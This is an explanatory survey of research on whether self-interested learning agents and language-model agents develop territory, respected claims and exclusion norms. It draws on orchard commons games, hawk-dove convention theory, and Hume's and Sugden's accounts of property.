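# Territory and exclusion norms among learning agents and language-model agents

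## What would count as territory or property among artificial agents

In the commons game, twelve software agents share an orchard laid out as a grid. Each agent earns reward only for the apples it collects, and a picked apple grows back only if other apples remain nearby. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind introduced the game in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017). Researchers have since used it and similar worlds to study when artificial agents take over a piece of ground and keep others off it. Whether anything that deserves to be called property can arise among agents that nobody has given human values is still an open question.

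At each time step, the chance that a new apple grows on an empty square depends on how many apples are within two squares of it. The chance is 10 percent with more than four apples, 5 percent with three or four, 1 percent with one or two, and zero with none. If agents pick a patch bare, it therefore stays bare until the orchard resets after the 1,000-step round. Each agent also carries a "time-out beam", which removes any agent it hits from the game for 25 steps. Firing it brings no reward, and the only drawback is the time spent chasing and aiming.

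An orchard like this is a common-pool resource, meaning that users find it hard to keep one another out and what one user takes is gone for the rest. Fisheries, groundwater and grazing land are the textbook cases. Economists expect self-interested users to deplete such a resource. Suppose, for illustration, that an apple left on the tree leads to two extra apples later, and that each of the twelve agents is equally likely to get any of the three. Waiting gives the group three apples instead of one, but the agent that waits gives up one apple now for an expected quarter of an apple later. An agent that understands this still cannot solve the problem alone, because the other agents get most of the benefit of its restraint.

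If a patch is fenced off with a single agent inside, that agent gets all three apples and benefits from waiting. Exclusion means keeping another agent from using a resource or entering an area, by whatever means. It matters economically because it turns a shared resource into a private good, whose owner has a reason to look after it. Human communities often preserve their commons by bargaining and building agreement instead, but Perolat and colleagues point out that their agents can't do either.

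### Two kinds of agent

The agents in the commons game are reinforcement learners, which start with no knowledge and adjust their behaviour by trial and error to gain more reward. Each one here is a small neural network that takes in the coloured squares around it and estimates the long-run reward for each of eight actions. At first the estimates are useless and the agent moves at random. After each step, the learning rule adds the reward received to the estimated value of the new situation, and shifts the old estimate a little towards that sum. Over time the agent picks the action with the highest estimate more and more often. Any concept it has of "apple", "neighbour" or "mine" comes from its history of rewards, and it treats the other agents as moving parts of the environment.

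In a language-model agent, a model trained on human text chooses the actions. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes such an agent as a model plus a "harness", the code that writes the prompts, keeps the records and handles the replies. The agent can know a great deal before it acts. *OpenSocialJax*, by Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), prints the full prompt for an orchard game called OpenHarvest. Before its first move, the agent reads that only its own points count, that a patch eaten bare produces nothing for the rest of the trial, and that a "zap" sends another agent back to a starting point and freezes it for 12 steps. A reinforcement learner would have to find this out by ruining patches and being zapped.

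The model also adds framing that is not in the prompt. The prompt's term is "other agents", but one agent running on Claude Opus 5.5 called them "rivals" in the notes it kept for itself.

### The dilemma in numbers

The orchard is one case of a social dilemma, a situation in which each party gains by behaviour that leaves everyone worse off. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, define it for two players with four payoffs. R is what each gets when both show restraint, and P is what each gets when both grab. When only one grabs, the grabber gets T and the restrained player gets S. The game is a social dilemma if:

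- R > P, so mutual restraint beats mutual greed;
- R > S, so mutual restraint beats being exploited;
- 2R > T + S, so mutual restraint beats taking turns at exploiting each other;
- T > R (greed: grabbing from a restrained partner pays best) or P > S (fear: if the partner is going to grab, it is better to grab too), or both.

Take two agents with one patch. If both leave enough apples for regrowth, each ends up with 3. If both strip it, each gets 1. If one strips while the other waits, the stripper gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Every condition holds, and greed (4 > 3) and fear (1 > 0) both push towards stripping. These are the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In two other classic games only one of the two motives is present:

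| Game | R | S | T | P | Greed | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | yes | yes |
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | yes | no |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | no | yes |

Chicken is the game that biologists call hawk-dove, and the theory of ownership as a convention starts from it.

Restraint is a single move in these tables, but in an orchard it is a way of behaving over hundreds of steps. Leibo and colleagues (2017) therefore classify whole policies, meaning an agent's rules for choosing actions, as restrained or grabbing according to some measured behaviour. Some policies fall into neither class, since restraint comes in degrees. They then run the classified policies against each other and use the average long-run returns as R, S, T and P. A game played out over time and space is a sequential social dilemma if the resulting table meets the conditions for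 at least one starting state.

The choice of which behaviour to measure matters because driving others out can be greedy in one game and thrifty in another, depending on the regrowth rule the designers wrote. In Gathering, the two-player apple game in that paper, a policy counts as grabbing if it fires the beam often. Apples there return on a fixed timer whatever the players do, so removing the other player conserves nothing. In the commons game, the same act removes a picker from an orchard that overpicking can kill, so it can help conserve the apples.

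With more than two players, the comparison is between what a restrained agent earns and what a grabbing agent earns, for each number of restrained agents among the others. Greed holds if grabbing earns more when most of the others are restrained, and fear holds if it earns more when few are. Guo and colleagues measured both payoffs in OpenHarvest with five copies of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. A line in the prompt told some copies that they cared about the whole group and told the rest that they cared only about their own score. Grabbing earned more however many of the others were restrained, so greed and fear both held. In a companion game, where apples grow only if someone cleans a river, greed held but fear did not, because a lone cleaner among shirkers earned more than a shirker in a group where nobody cleaned.

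### Three grades of holding

If one agent spends the whole round in the north-west corner of the orchard and no other agent picks there, several different things could be happening, and experimenters often treat them as the same.

Property among artificial agents could take the form of a defended territory, an area that an agent holds by driving others out. Strassmann and Queller (2014), in *Privatization and Property in Biology*, define an animal's territory as an area that it controls, uses and defends. Defence separates a territory from a home range, where the animal merely spends its time. The observable test is whether others enter, leave because the holder drives them out, and return if the holder stops. An agent that stays in one corner because the apples are good there, and never has to fire at others to keep them out, has a home range.

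A respected claim is a holding that others leave alone even when nothing forces them to. Such a claim is hard to establish. *Property in non-human primates* (Brosnan, 2011) reviews experiments in which dominant long-tailed macaques left an object with a weaker animal as long as the weaker one held it and could carry it off. When the experimenters tethered the object to the floor or gave it a long trailing string, the dominant animal typically took it. Among hamadryas baboons, the possessor only had to be near the object. But Brosnan warns that an animal may hold back only to avoid a fight, and an artificial agent that has been hit by the beam a few hundred times may hold back only to avoid being hit again.

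A fair test therefore has to make trespass both profitable and safe. The experimenter would fill the corner with apples, disable the holder's beam, and give the other agents time to discover the change, because a reinforcement learner may keep avoiding a place out of habit until a random move takes it back in. Perolat and colleagues ran their game with the beam disabled, but those agents trained without it from the start. That run can show what agents learn in the absence of force, but not whether agents that others had once driven out would still stay away after the beam was gone.

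Agents can also stay out of an area for convenience. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), a language model wrote programs to play Gathering. One of the best programs assigns every square to whichever agent can walk to it soonest, and no agent ever fires the beam. The borders shift every time the agents move, and an agent that landed beside another's apples would at once have them on its own side. On a map, this division looks like a set of respected claims, but the agents give up very little by staying out, so it is weak evidence of respect.

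An exclusion norm is a pattern in which a group disapproves of or punishes trespass, whoever the holder is, so evidence for one has to come from bystanders. Brosnan reports that ravens with no part in a quarrel attack a bird that steals from another. Macaques more often challenged older possessors, who scream less and so attract less help, and the original researchers interpreted this as a sign that third parties support possession. The same test works for agents in an orchard. An experimenter can have one agent enter another's ground while a third, with nothing of its own at stake, looks on, and then repeat the trial with a different holder. If the onlooker reacts only on behalf of one particular agent, the reaction shows an alliance rather than a group norm.

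A reaction to trespass can matter even if it doesn't stop the trespasser. In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) call behaviour normative when a conventional pattern of sanctioning, one that holds among strangers, encourages it or discourages its opposite. On their account, everyone who sees or hears about a sanction also learns from it what is acceptable. Single acts of punishment fall well short of such a pattern. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, one Claude agent noted that zapping the agent that stripped the most patches had not stopped it. The agent that wrote the note had its own apples to protect and did not mention support from any other agent.

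Even consistent behaviour may mislead, because imitation or strategy can produce the same conduct as shared expectations, as Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) argue in *Behavior is Not Enough*. They had language-model agents play a 20-round game of paying into a common pot, and after each round they privately asked every agent which contribution was typical and which was acceptable. Asking these questions raised average contributions in all four model families, by between 0.58 and 1.39 on a scale of ten, perhaps because the agents saw their own earlier answers before deciding again. So language-model agents can be interviewed, but the interviews disturb what they measure. Reinforcement learners can't be interviewed because they don't use language, so for them the bystander test is about the best evidence possible.

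Property in the strict sense is a respected claim backed by an exclusion norm. Strassmann and Queller use the word more broadly, for outside resources that an organism controls and saves for later benefit, such as a rodent's store of seeds. That usage suits a survey of biology, but applying it to the orchard would settle by definition the question in dispute, whether ground held with a beam is already property.

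### Where human values can enter

Human values, or at least human choices, can get into these experiments through the reward, the available actions, the layout of the world and the training data.

The commons game rewards each agent only for its own apples. A designer who adds a social preference, a term that depends on what other agents receive, is putting in a value by hand. The designer also decides how patient the agents are by setting the discount rate, though this choice is less visible. In the commons game, a reward counts for 99 percent as much with each step of delay, so an apple a hundred steps away counts for about 37 percent. For a language-model agent, the prompt specifies much of what the reward otherwise would, as in the lines about caring for the group or for oneself.

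The available actions matter because agents can learn to exclude others only if the environment gives them a way to do it. In comparable experiments with human players, participants could pay a fee to fine one another. Perolat and colleagues replaced the fine with the beam because it acts within the game and not just on the scores. The beam makes exclusion possible, but the agents must learn whether excluding others increases their reward. *Accelerating Network-Agent Dispersion* (2026), which models agents spreading out over a network, goes much further by building ownership into the rules, so no agent learns it. An agent alone on an unowned node becomes its owner, and any later arrival must leave at the next step.

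A map's layout also influences exclusion, though less obviously. Perolat and colleagues varied how easily an agent could keep others out by drawing some maps with walled regions that had a single entrance, and others with the same apples but more entrances or no inner walls. A walled region with one entrance provides most of the barrier an agent needs to exclude others, but it implies no norm about who should be allowed in.

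The issue of training data applies mainly to language-model agents. *TerraLingua* (2026) describes a simulated world that begins with little more than basic resources and other agents, but the models placed in it already have broad knowledge of human social life. Leibo and colleagues (2026) build their theory on this prior knowledge, treating the individual as already immersed in a culture, and concede that their approach explains less about how culture originated.

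No experiment could exclude human values in all four ways, since someone has to draw the map. "Without human values" is more useful in a narrower sense, where the reward counts only the agent's own gains, no rule names an owner, and no human text is used. The commons game meets that standard, though it is debatable whether its beam and walls bring in human values.

### The views in dispute

One view holds that ownership is a convention, one of several stable patterns that each agent follows because the others do, and that self-interest is enough to sustain it. The commons game is the main evidence that self-interested learners can at least partly establish such a convention by trial and error. Another view is that property rests on social motives built into the agents, such as a dislike of unequal shares. A third is that exclusion norms need punishment by the whole group. Supporters of these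 views disagree about whether agents that take over a corner have discovered territory or have only learned to use a weapon and a doorway that the designers supplied. They also disagree about whether a defended area is property or just a place that others have learned to avoid. Finally, they disagree about whether language-model agents that divide up an orchard and respect the boundaries would be a new case of ownership arising among artificial agents, or might only be repeating what people have written about property.

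## The view that ownership is a convention among self-interested agents

The classic argument that property can grow out of self-interest comes from the Scottish philosopher David Hume. In *Of the origin of justice and property*, a section of the *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), he begins by arguing that possessions cause conflict because there are never enough for everyone and they keep their full value when someone else takes them. By contrast, nobody can steal another person's peace of mind, and an attacker who cripples someone gains no strength by it. Hume thought that goodwill towards strangers was far too weak to stop people from taking each other's possessions.

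In Hume's account, a convention stops them. Each person sees that they benefit from leaving others in possession of their goods, provided that the others do the same. Nobody has to promise this, just as two men can row a boat together without promising each other to pull. The rule takes hold slowly, as people repeatedly experience the trouble that comes from breaking it, and each experience makes them surer of how others will behave. Greed itself gives people a reason to hold back, because they acquire more in a stable society than in one where everyone grabs. Hume concludes that the convention doesn't depend on whether human nature is good or wicked, only on whether people are sharp enough to see where their interest lies.

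Hume held that people would never have thought of property if goods had been as plentiful as air, or if everyone had cared about others as much as about themselves. Experimenters can test this on artificial agents. If he was right, selfish agents that face scarcity should claim property, and those claims should fade if a designer makes goods unlimited or builds in enough concern for others.

Hume also noticed that a single act of justice can be a plain loss, as when someone returns a fortune to a miser, and that respecting possessions benefits a person only when most other people do it too. This makes it hard to explain why anyone would go first. The economist Robert Sugden (2005) takes up the problem in *Property*, a chapter of *The Economics of Rights, Co-operation and Welfare*. He asks whether self-enforcing rules of property could evolve, without formal law, among individuals concerned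 only with their own interests. Biologists had already worked out a game that helps to answer this question.

### The hawk-dove game

In *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) analysed how animals should behave when two of them want the same thing. They looked for an "evolutionarily stable strategy", one that no mutant can beat once the whole population has adopted it. The same test works for learning agents if we replace the mutant with an agent that tries a different strategy.

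In the hawk-dove game, two agents meet over a resource worth V. A hawk fights for it, and a dove gives way to a hawk. Losing a fight lowers an agent's payoff by C, which is more than V.

- A hawk that meets a dove gets V, and the dove gets 0.
- Two doves share, and each gets V/2.
- Two hawks fight. Each has an even chance of winning V or paying C, so each gets (V − C)/2 on average.

With V = 4 and C = 6, a hawk gets 4 against a dove, two doves get 2 each, and two hawks get −1 each. The total is 4 whether the agents share or one gives way, and only fighting reduces it. A rule that gives everything to one side therefore wastes no more than equal division does.

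Suppose that a fraction p of the population plays hawk. The average payoffs are:

- Hawk: p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V
- Dove: (1 − p)V/2

Setting the two payoffs equal gives V − pC = 0, or p = V/C. Hawk has the higher payoff and spreads when hawks are rarer than that, and dove does when hawks are more common, so the population settles at V/C, which is two thirds in the example. The averages are the same whether two thirds of the agents always fight or every agent fights two thirds of the time. Four meetings in nine end in a fight, and the average payoff is 2/3. Agents that never fought would average 2, so fighting wastes two thirds of the possible gain.

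Now suppose the agents can tell which of them was there first. An agent playing the bourgeois strategy fights if it is the holder and yields if it is the newcomer. Assume that each agent is the holder in half of its meetings, and that everyone else already plays bourgeois.

- Another bourgeois agent gets V as holder and 0 as newcomer, an average of V/2, or 2.
- A hawk gets V as holder, because the newcomer yields, but has to fight as newcomer. Its average is V/2 + (V − C)/4, or 1.5.
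- A dove gets V/2 as holder, because it shares with a newcomer that doesn't fight, and 0 as newcomer. Its average is V/4, or 1.

Neither hawks nor doves can invade a population that follows this convention. A newcomer yields out of self-interest rather than kindness, because the holder will fight, and the holder fights because the newcomer will yield.

A few bourgeois agents can also spread in a population that has settled at the mixture of hawks and doves. Against the mixture they earn 2/3, the same as everyone else. When they meet each other they earn 2, while an agent playing the mixture earns about 1.33 against them. As long as they sometimes meet each other, they therefore do better than the rest. This partly answers Hume's difficulty, since early adopters lose nothing on average by respecting holders.

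The result depends on fights being damaging enough. If C were 2 instead of 6, a hawk in the bourgeois population would earn 2.5 and the rule would collapse. Parker and Rubenstein (1981), in *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts*, argue that the same is true of contests won by whoever holds out longer, where a rule based on roles is stable only if a real fight would do enough damage. They add that animals following such a rule normally never show how they would fight. This could matter for learning agents, because after a long time without fighting, they get new evidence that fights are harmful only when a mistake leads to one.

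The agents also have to know who the holder is. Maynard Smith (1982), in *Asymmetric games*, makes the strong assumption that both contestants know their roles for certain. If newcomers in the example mistook themselves for holders in one meeting out of ten, the average payoff would fall from 2 to 1.7. The economist Herbert Gintis built on Maynard Smith and Parker's model to explain respect for possession where no law enforces it. Gintis (2007), in *The evolution of private property*, connects this respect with the extra value that people put on things because they already have them. An excerpt on the economics site Econlib (2013) describes Gintis's favourite animal evidence, the biologist Nick Davies's study of speckled wood butterflies, whose territories are patches of sunlight on the forest floor. The resident drove off the intruder even if the resident had arrived only seconds earlier.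 When Davies tricked two butterflies into both behaving as the resident, their contest lasted about ten times as long as usual.

### Why the holder and not the newcomer?

The opposite rule, under which the newcomer fights and the holder yields, gives the same average payoffs as the bourgeois rule, which is a problem for anyone who wants to explain ownership by these payoffs. Two agents that follow the opposite rule each get 4 as newcomer and 0 as holder, an average of 2. A hawk among them wins 4 as newcomer and fights as holder, for an average of 1.5. A dove gets 2 as newcomer and 0 as holder, for an average of 1.

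| Average payoff to | Everyone else plays bourgeois | Everyone else plays the opposite rule |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Dove | 1 | 1 |
| Bourgeois | 2 | 0.5 |
| Opposite rule | 0.5 | 2 |

When agents following different rules meet, they either both fight or both hold back, and their payoffs average 0.5. Whichever of the two rules more than half the population follows does better and takes over. So the game explains why selfish agents might use some rule based on who was there first, but not why the rule should favour the holder.

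Hume's own explanation is psychological. In *Of the rules, which determine property*, he supposes that people forming a new society would naturally let everyone keep what they have, because we grow fond of what we are used to having and don't miss what we never had. Property also resembles possession, and people tend to connect things that resemble each other. Hume suspected that such rules are "principally fix'd by the imagination", and admitted that the imagination can decide hard cases badly. In one old story, messengers from two Greek colonies race to claim a deserted city, and the slower one throws a spear that sticks in the gate before the other arrives. Hume thought nobody could settle which colony owned the city.

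Sugden generalizes the idea in a 1989 essay that Collins (2013) quotes at length in *Spontaneous order*. The convention that establishes itself fastest wins, and people are quick to adopt one that resembles a convention they already follow. Sugden's route to work crossed a bridge too narrow for two cars. When Sugden first faced the problem, he expected the driver nearer the bridge to go first, by analogy with "first come, first served", and this was indeed the local practice. Since a bare majority is enough to move a population towards one convention, even a weak shared expectation could decide which convention wins.

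Some experimental evidence from people supports this. In *Possession is Nine-Tenths of the Law*, Fabbri, Rizzolli and Maruotti (2020) had participants play the hawk-dove game with one of them in possession of the prize. Where possession produced coordination, participants always coordinated on the holder keeping the prize, most strongly when the holder had earned it. But the participants had all grown up with property, so the experiment can't show where they got the expectation that holders keep what they have. A reinforcement learner that begins with random behaviour has no other situation to draw an analogy from.

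A tie-breaker for learners has to come from the payoffs. For example, the holder might know the ground better and so gain more from it. Suppose the resource is worth 5 to the holder and still 4 to the newcomer. Bourgeois agents then average 2.5 among themselves, agents following the opposite rule average 2, and each agent in a mixed pair averages 0.75. Bourgeois now wins from any starting share above about 42 percent instead of 50, but the opposite rule remains stable once established.

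A rule that favours the holder can also work better because a patch has only one holder but may have several newcomers. If two newcomers arrive at once under the opposite rule, both are supposed to fight, so they fight each other.

In a setting like the orchard, the opposite rule has a further disadvantage that the simple game leaves out. A newcomer that takes a patch becomes its holder and has to give it up to the next arrival. In the game the winner collects V immediately, but waiting for apples to regrow benefits only an agent that can keep its patch. This is probably the best reason to expect ownership among agents that harvest a renewable resource. It also weakens the claim that ownership is merely a convention, because the holder's rule would then prevail by working better than the opposite rule.

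### Agents that learn whom to visit

In the calculations so far, agents meet at random. Foley, Forber and colleagues (2018), in *Conflict and Convention in Dynamic Networks*, built a model in which agents learn both how to behave and whom to visit. In each round every agent visits one other, and the host and the visitor each play hawk or dove. A hawk that meets a dove earns 1, and two hawks earn nothing. A dove earns something in between, and it earns more when it shares with another dove than when it gives way to a hawk.

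Each agent keeps one pair of weights for acting as host, another for acting as visitor, and a list of weights for choosing whom to visit. It picks each option with a probability proportional to its weight, except that in most runs it picks at random 1 percent of the time. After each round it shrinks the old weights by 1 percent and adds the payoff to the weight of the option it chose. An agent that begins with a weight of 1 on each option and earns 1 by playing hawk will have 1.99 on hawk and 0.99 on dove, so it will then play hawk in that role about two times in three. The agents have no beliefs about each other and don't see what the others earn.

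The runs lasted a million rounds. When agents chose their hosts at random and the payoffs favoured neither role, half of the populations ended up with the ownership rule and half with the opposite rule, as expected. This is good, though limited, evidence for the convention view, because very simple learners with no concern for others found a rule that avoids fights.

The results changed when the agents also learned whom to visit. When payoffs were symmetric, the opposite of the ownership rule, which Foley and colleagues call a host-guest norm, became by far the most common outcome in populations of both 20 and 2,000. Ownership was more common only when the payoffs favoured it very strongly.

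The process usually starts with an agent that happens to play dove as host. Visitors do well there, so they return and learn to play hawk when they visit. The host then repeatedly faces hawks and learns to yield even more reliably. Eventually it visits another host that yields, and learns to play hawk as a visitor. It now follows the complete host-guest rule, and the other agents soon learn it too. No similar process helps the ownership rule, because visitors learn to avoid hosts that fight.

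Foley and colleagues conclude that territory is probably common in nature because holding ground is valuable in itself, not because ownership is a convenient way to avoid fights. Two of them, the philosophers Rory Smead and Patrick Forber, turn this into a dilemma for the convention view in *Convention and the Origins of Ownership* (2020). Ownership rarely evolves when the stakes are low enough for it to be a true convention, and it is no longer conventional when the stakes are high enough for it to predominate. They suggest that a rule could begin for some other reason and become a convention later.

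It is hard to say how much of this carries over to an orchard. In the model, a host that gives way keeps its place or can find another without severe loss, and even the loser of an encounter earns something. An orchard agent that gives up a good patch of apples may lose hundreds of steps of harvest. But orchard agents choose where to go, and they may well learn to seek out neighbours that are easy to push aside. The safest reading is that when agents can pick their opponents, ownership needs more than an asymmetry and a fear of fighting.

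### When some agents are stronger

Both rules treat agents as equals, in that each is sometimes the holder and sometimes the newcomer, and a fight would hurt either side. *Avoiding the Bullies* (Foley, Smead and colleagues, 2021), by the same group, gives each agent a rank. When two hawks meet, the higher-ranked one earns f and the other earns nothing. The researchers varied f from 0, where rank makes no difference, to 1, where the stronger agent wins the full prize unharmed. In their main example, a dove earns 0.6 from another dove and 0.4 from a hawk.

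The important threshold is f = 0.4, which equals the payoff for giving way. Below it, even the strongest agent does better by yielding to a hawk than by fighting. Above it, an agent that outranks its opponent earns more by fighting a hawk than by yielding, and more by taking everything from a dove than by sharing, so it no longer has a reason to respect a rule about who was there first.

With random meetings among 20 agents, every agent followed one of the two rules as long as f was below the threshold, and each rule appeared in half of the runs. Just above the threshold, the top-ranked agent fought both at home and away, while the others kept following the rule. More agents stopped following it as f rose, and near f = 0.7 the convention collapsed, with the top half of the ranking always fighting and the bottom half always yielding. So moderate inequality doesn't destroy a convention, but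 when the gap is large enough, rank decides who fights and who yields.

When agents could choose whom to visit, a convention survived at every level of f. Agents learned to stay away from stronger hosts that fought. At most about a fifth of them became full-time hawks, and most of the rest followed a stable rule. Above the threshold, that rule was always host-guest, in which hosts yield to visitors, rather than ownership. Ownership requires visitors to yield, but every agent except the weakest can find somebody weaker to visit and beat. Hosts then learn to give way because most of their visitors can beat them. Foley and colleagues wonder whether "convention" is still the right word when only one of the two rules can survive.

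In a final version, rank depended on how much an agent had earned and was updated every 1,000 rounds. Above the same threshold, agents went through cycles in which a popular host earned a lot, rose in rank and began to fight at home. Its visitors then left, its earnings fell, and it eventually went back to yielding. Over time, each agent spent about the same amount of time at every rank, and long-run inequality disappeared. About 11 percent of meetings ended in a fight, compared with 31 percent when meetings were random and ranks were fixed. The host-guest rule persisted throughout, even though no agent kept the same position for long.

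Equal weapons are therefore a substantive assumption in experiments with artificial agents. If every agent has the same beam, a rule of deferring to whoever holds an area may emerge. But if some agents shoot faster or aim better, others may avoid an area only because its holder is stronger.

### From a convention to disapproval

Even a stable bourgeois rule lacks the group disapproval that property requires, because only the holder resists the newcomer and bystanders play no part. Legal theorists require more than group disapproval. *Much of the "Economics of Property Rights" Devalues Property and Legal Rights* follows them in treating possession as control of a resource and property as involving legally sanctioned rights.

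Sugden's answer, in *Rights, Co-operation and Welfare* (2005), is that people come to see some conventions as moral rules. He argues that a rule is likely to acquire moral force if nearly everyone in the community follows it, and if anyone who follows it is better off when the people they deal with follow it too. In the example, a bourgeois agent earns 2 against another bourgeois agent and −0.5 against a hawk, so it has reason to want hawks to follow the convention. It earns 3 against a dove, which suggests that agents would object to others claiming too much but never to others claiming too little.

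But people can want others to obey a rule without condemning them on a stranger's behalf. Hume explained this condemnation by sympathy. On his account, self-interest leads people to set up the rules, but they disapprove of a distant theft because they share the victim's distress. His account therefore relies on a social motive as well as self-interest. A reinforcement learner rewarded only for its own apples has no such sympathy, so by Hume's reasoning it might learn to respect holdings and still be indifferent when one neighbour robs another.

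### What the view predicts for learners

If the convention view is right, selfish learners need three things to develop rules about possession. They must be able to tell holders from newcomers, fights must do more harm than the prize is worth, and the agents must meet often enough to learn from the results. Their rewards should not need a term for the welfare of others. Fights should be frequent early in training and become rare as newcomers learn to back off, while holders stay ready to fight. Making fights less harmful should bring the fighting back.

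The view also implies that if convention alone decides who keeps a resource, some runs should end with holders giving way to newcomers when training is repeated. If every run ends with the holder in possession, something else must favour the holder, such as the future harvest from a patch or a doorway that is easy to guard.

Hume's account and the biologists' hawk-dove game predict different results if an experimenter disables the holder's weapon. In the hawk-dove game, a newcomer yields only because the holder will fight, so it should move in once it discovers that the holder is harmless. In Hume's account, people leave each other's goods alone because they expect the same in return. Such agents might go on respecting a harmless neighbour, but only if they can recognise one another, have holdings of their own to lose, and can learn that a raid today leads to a raid on their own patch later.

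## The case from self-interested learners in the commons game

The convention view predicts how selfish learners should behave, and in 2017 researchers at DeepMind began training and observing such learners in two studies. Leibo and colleagues examined when two agents competing for apples begin to fire a beam at each other. Perolat and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, then added the beam to a game in which twelve agents share an orchard that can permanently run out of apples.

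### Scarcity and the beam in Gathering

In Gathering, two hits from the beam remove a player for a while without directly changing either player's reward. Leibo and colleagues varied how long a picked apple took to return and how long a player stayed out. They trained agents for 40 million steps and measured how often the agents fired while both were in play. Agents fired often when apples were scarce and removals were long, and less often when apples were plentiful or removals were brief. These differences appeared early in training, and any later changes in the firing rate were almost always increases.

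The agents get no reward for fighting itself. *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017), a plain-language account of the work, explains that a hit gives the shooter time alone with the scarce apples. When apples regrew faster than one agent could pick them, time alone had no benefit, and even patient agents did not learn to fire. When apples were scarcer, more patient agents were more aggressive, because firing takes time now and its benefit comes only later. Agents with larger neural networks were also more aggressive, probably because hitting a moving opponent is harder to learn than picking apples.

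Longer removals make aggression more common in Gathering, whereas a more damaging defeat makes fighting rarer in the hawk-dove game. The effects differ because an agent in Gathering benefits from its opponent's absence, while a hawk gains nothing from its opponent's injury.

Leibo and colleagues also estimated the game's payoffs by matching agents trained in harsh settings against agents trained in easy ones. Most of the dilemmas they found were Prisoner's Dilemmas. Two aggressive agents take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never does. An agent facing an aggressor therefore does better by fighting back than by giving way. The bourgeois rule is stable only if a newcomer does better by giving way, so these versions of Gathering are poorly suited to studying ownership as a convention.

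### How quickly apples return

In the commons game, one hit removes an agent. The twelve agents are Q-learners, which learn by estimating the value of each action. All of their moves are random at the start of training, and one in ten is still random at the end. With eight actions to choose from, an agent that had learned never to fire would still fire about once in 80 steps.

A 25-step time-out matters because apples can grow back before the victim returns. Suppose that a square is bare, that two apples remain within two squares of it, and that nobody picks them. The chance that nothing grows there in one step is 0.99, so the chance that nothing grows in 25 steps is 0.99 multiplied by itself 25 times, or about 0.78. An apple therefore returns during the time-out with a probability of about 22 percent. In general the probability is 1 − (1 − p)^25, where p is the chance per step:

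| Apples nearby | Chance per step | Average wait | Chance of return within 25 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Never returns | 0 |
| 1 or 2 | 1% | 100 steps | 22% |
| 3 or 4 | 5% | 20 steps | 72% |
| More than 4 | 10% | 10 steps | 93% |

In a thick patch, then, nearly all the apples an agent has picked can grow back before its rival returns, while in a thin patch most will still be missing. The last few apples are also the most valuable to leave unpicked, because the chance of regrowth falls in steps as neighbouring apples disappear. Going from three neighbours to two cuts it to a fifth of what it was, and losing the last neighbour reduces it to zero.

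Perolat and colleagues first trained one agent alone on a small map, where an agent moving at random sometimes takes every apple. The trained agent learned to harvest along a nearly optimal route and kept the apples growing. This kind of learner can therefore discover restraint when no other agent can take the apples it leaves behind.

### Four measures of how a group fares

An agent's own score is a poor measure of how the group is doing, so Perolat and colleagues introduced four social outcome metrics. They compute each metric per round and track its average over training. In the definitions, N is the number of agents, T is the number of steps in a round, and Ri is the number of apples that agent i collects.

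- **Efficiency** is the number of apples the group collects per step: U = (R1 + … + RN)/T.
- **Equality** is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality: E = 1 − D/(2N × total apples). D is the sum of the differences |Ri − Rj| over all pairs of agents, with each pair counted in both orders. E is 1 if everyone collects the same amount and 1/N if one agent collects everything.
- **Sustainability** is the average time at which agents collect apples: S = (t1 + … + tN)/N, where ti is the average step at which agent i picks one.
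- **Peace** is the average number of agents in play: P = (NT − Z)/T, where Z is the total number of steps that agents spend in time-out.

In an example round of 1,000 steps, twelve agents collect 600 apples at a steady pace. Four of them get 120 apples each and the other eight get 15 each, and the agents hit each other with the beam 120 times. Efficiency is 0.6, equality is about 0.53 and sustainability is about 500. If the agents had collected all 600 apples at a steady pace in the first half of the round, sustainability would be about 250. The hits add up to 3,000 steps in time-out, so peace is (12,000 − 3,000)/1,000, or 9. Some later work, including *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (Caftory, Zemach and colleagues, 2026), also divides peace by the number of agents, which would give 0.75 here.

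None of the four metrics records where the agents are. High efficiency with low peace could result from agents guarding separate areas or from fighting across the whole map, so an experimenter also has to track positions to identify territories.

### Plenty, collapse and recovery

The main experiment uses a large open map. One agent cannot strip it alone, but several together easily can. All twelve agents have the beam.

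For roughly the first 900 rounds, the agents wander and pick whatever apples they bump into. The apples stay dense, and efficiency is close to its peak. Over time the agents learn to head for the denser patches. They also learn not to fire, because they gain nothing by removing a neighbour when apples are everywhere, and peace rises.

From about round 900, the agents are so good at picking apples that sustainability, which was already slipping, drops sharply. At the worst of the collapse, they strip the orchard bare by about step 500, and nothing more can grow until the next round. They collect less than half as many apples as they did when they were moving at random, so every agent is worse off despite being better at picking.

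Recovery begins at about round 1,500. With few apples left, agents discover that hitting a neighbour saves an apple the neighbour would have taken. At first they fire only when apples are very scarce, as in Gathering, but they gradually learn to fire when apples are more abundant too. Peace falls steadily, while efficiency and sustainability rise until they slightly exceed their levels before the collapse. In the later rounds, the apples last until the round ends.

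Perolat and colleagues attribute the recovery to a fall in the number of agents in play. If each agent is hit once for every 75 steps it spends in the orchard, and each hit puts it in time-out for 25 steps, then on average nine of the twelve agents are picking. This relieves the pressure on the apples even if the nine pick as fast as they can.

The remaining nine agents still have little reason to hold back. In the earlier example, an apple left on the tree becomes three, so an agent that waits can expect a quarter of an apple with twelve agents in play and a third with nine. Waiting would yield more than taking the apple now only with fewer than three agents in play, so in this example the fighting saves the orchard without giving any agent a good reason to wait.

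Perolat and colleagues also trained agents with the beam disabled, so that they could not remove each other. Final sustainability was considerably lower than with the beam, and the agents often used up the apples before the end of the round. This supports the explanation, since the learners and their selfish reward were the same in both cases.

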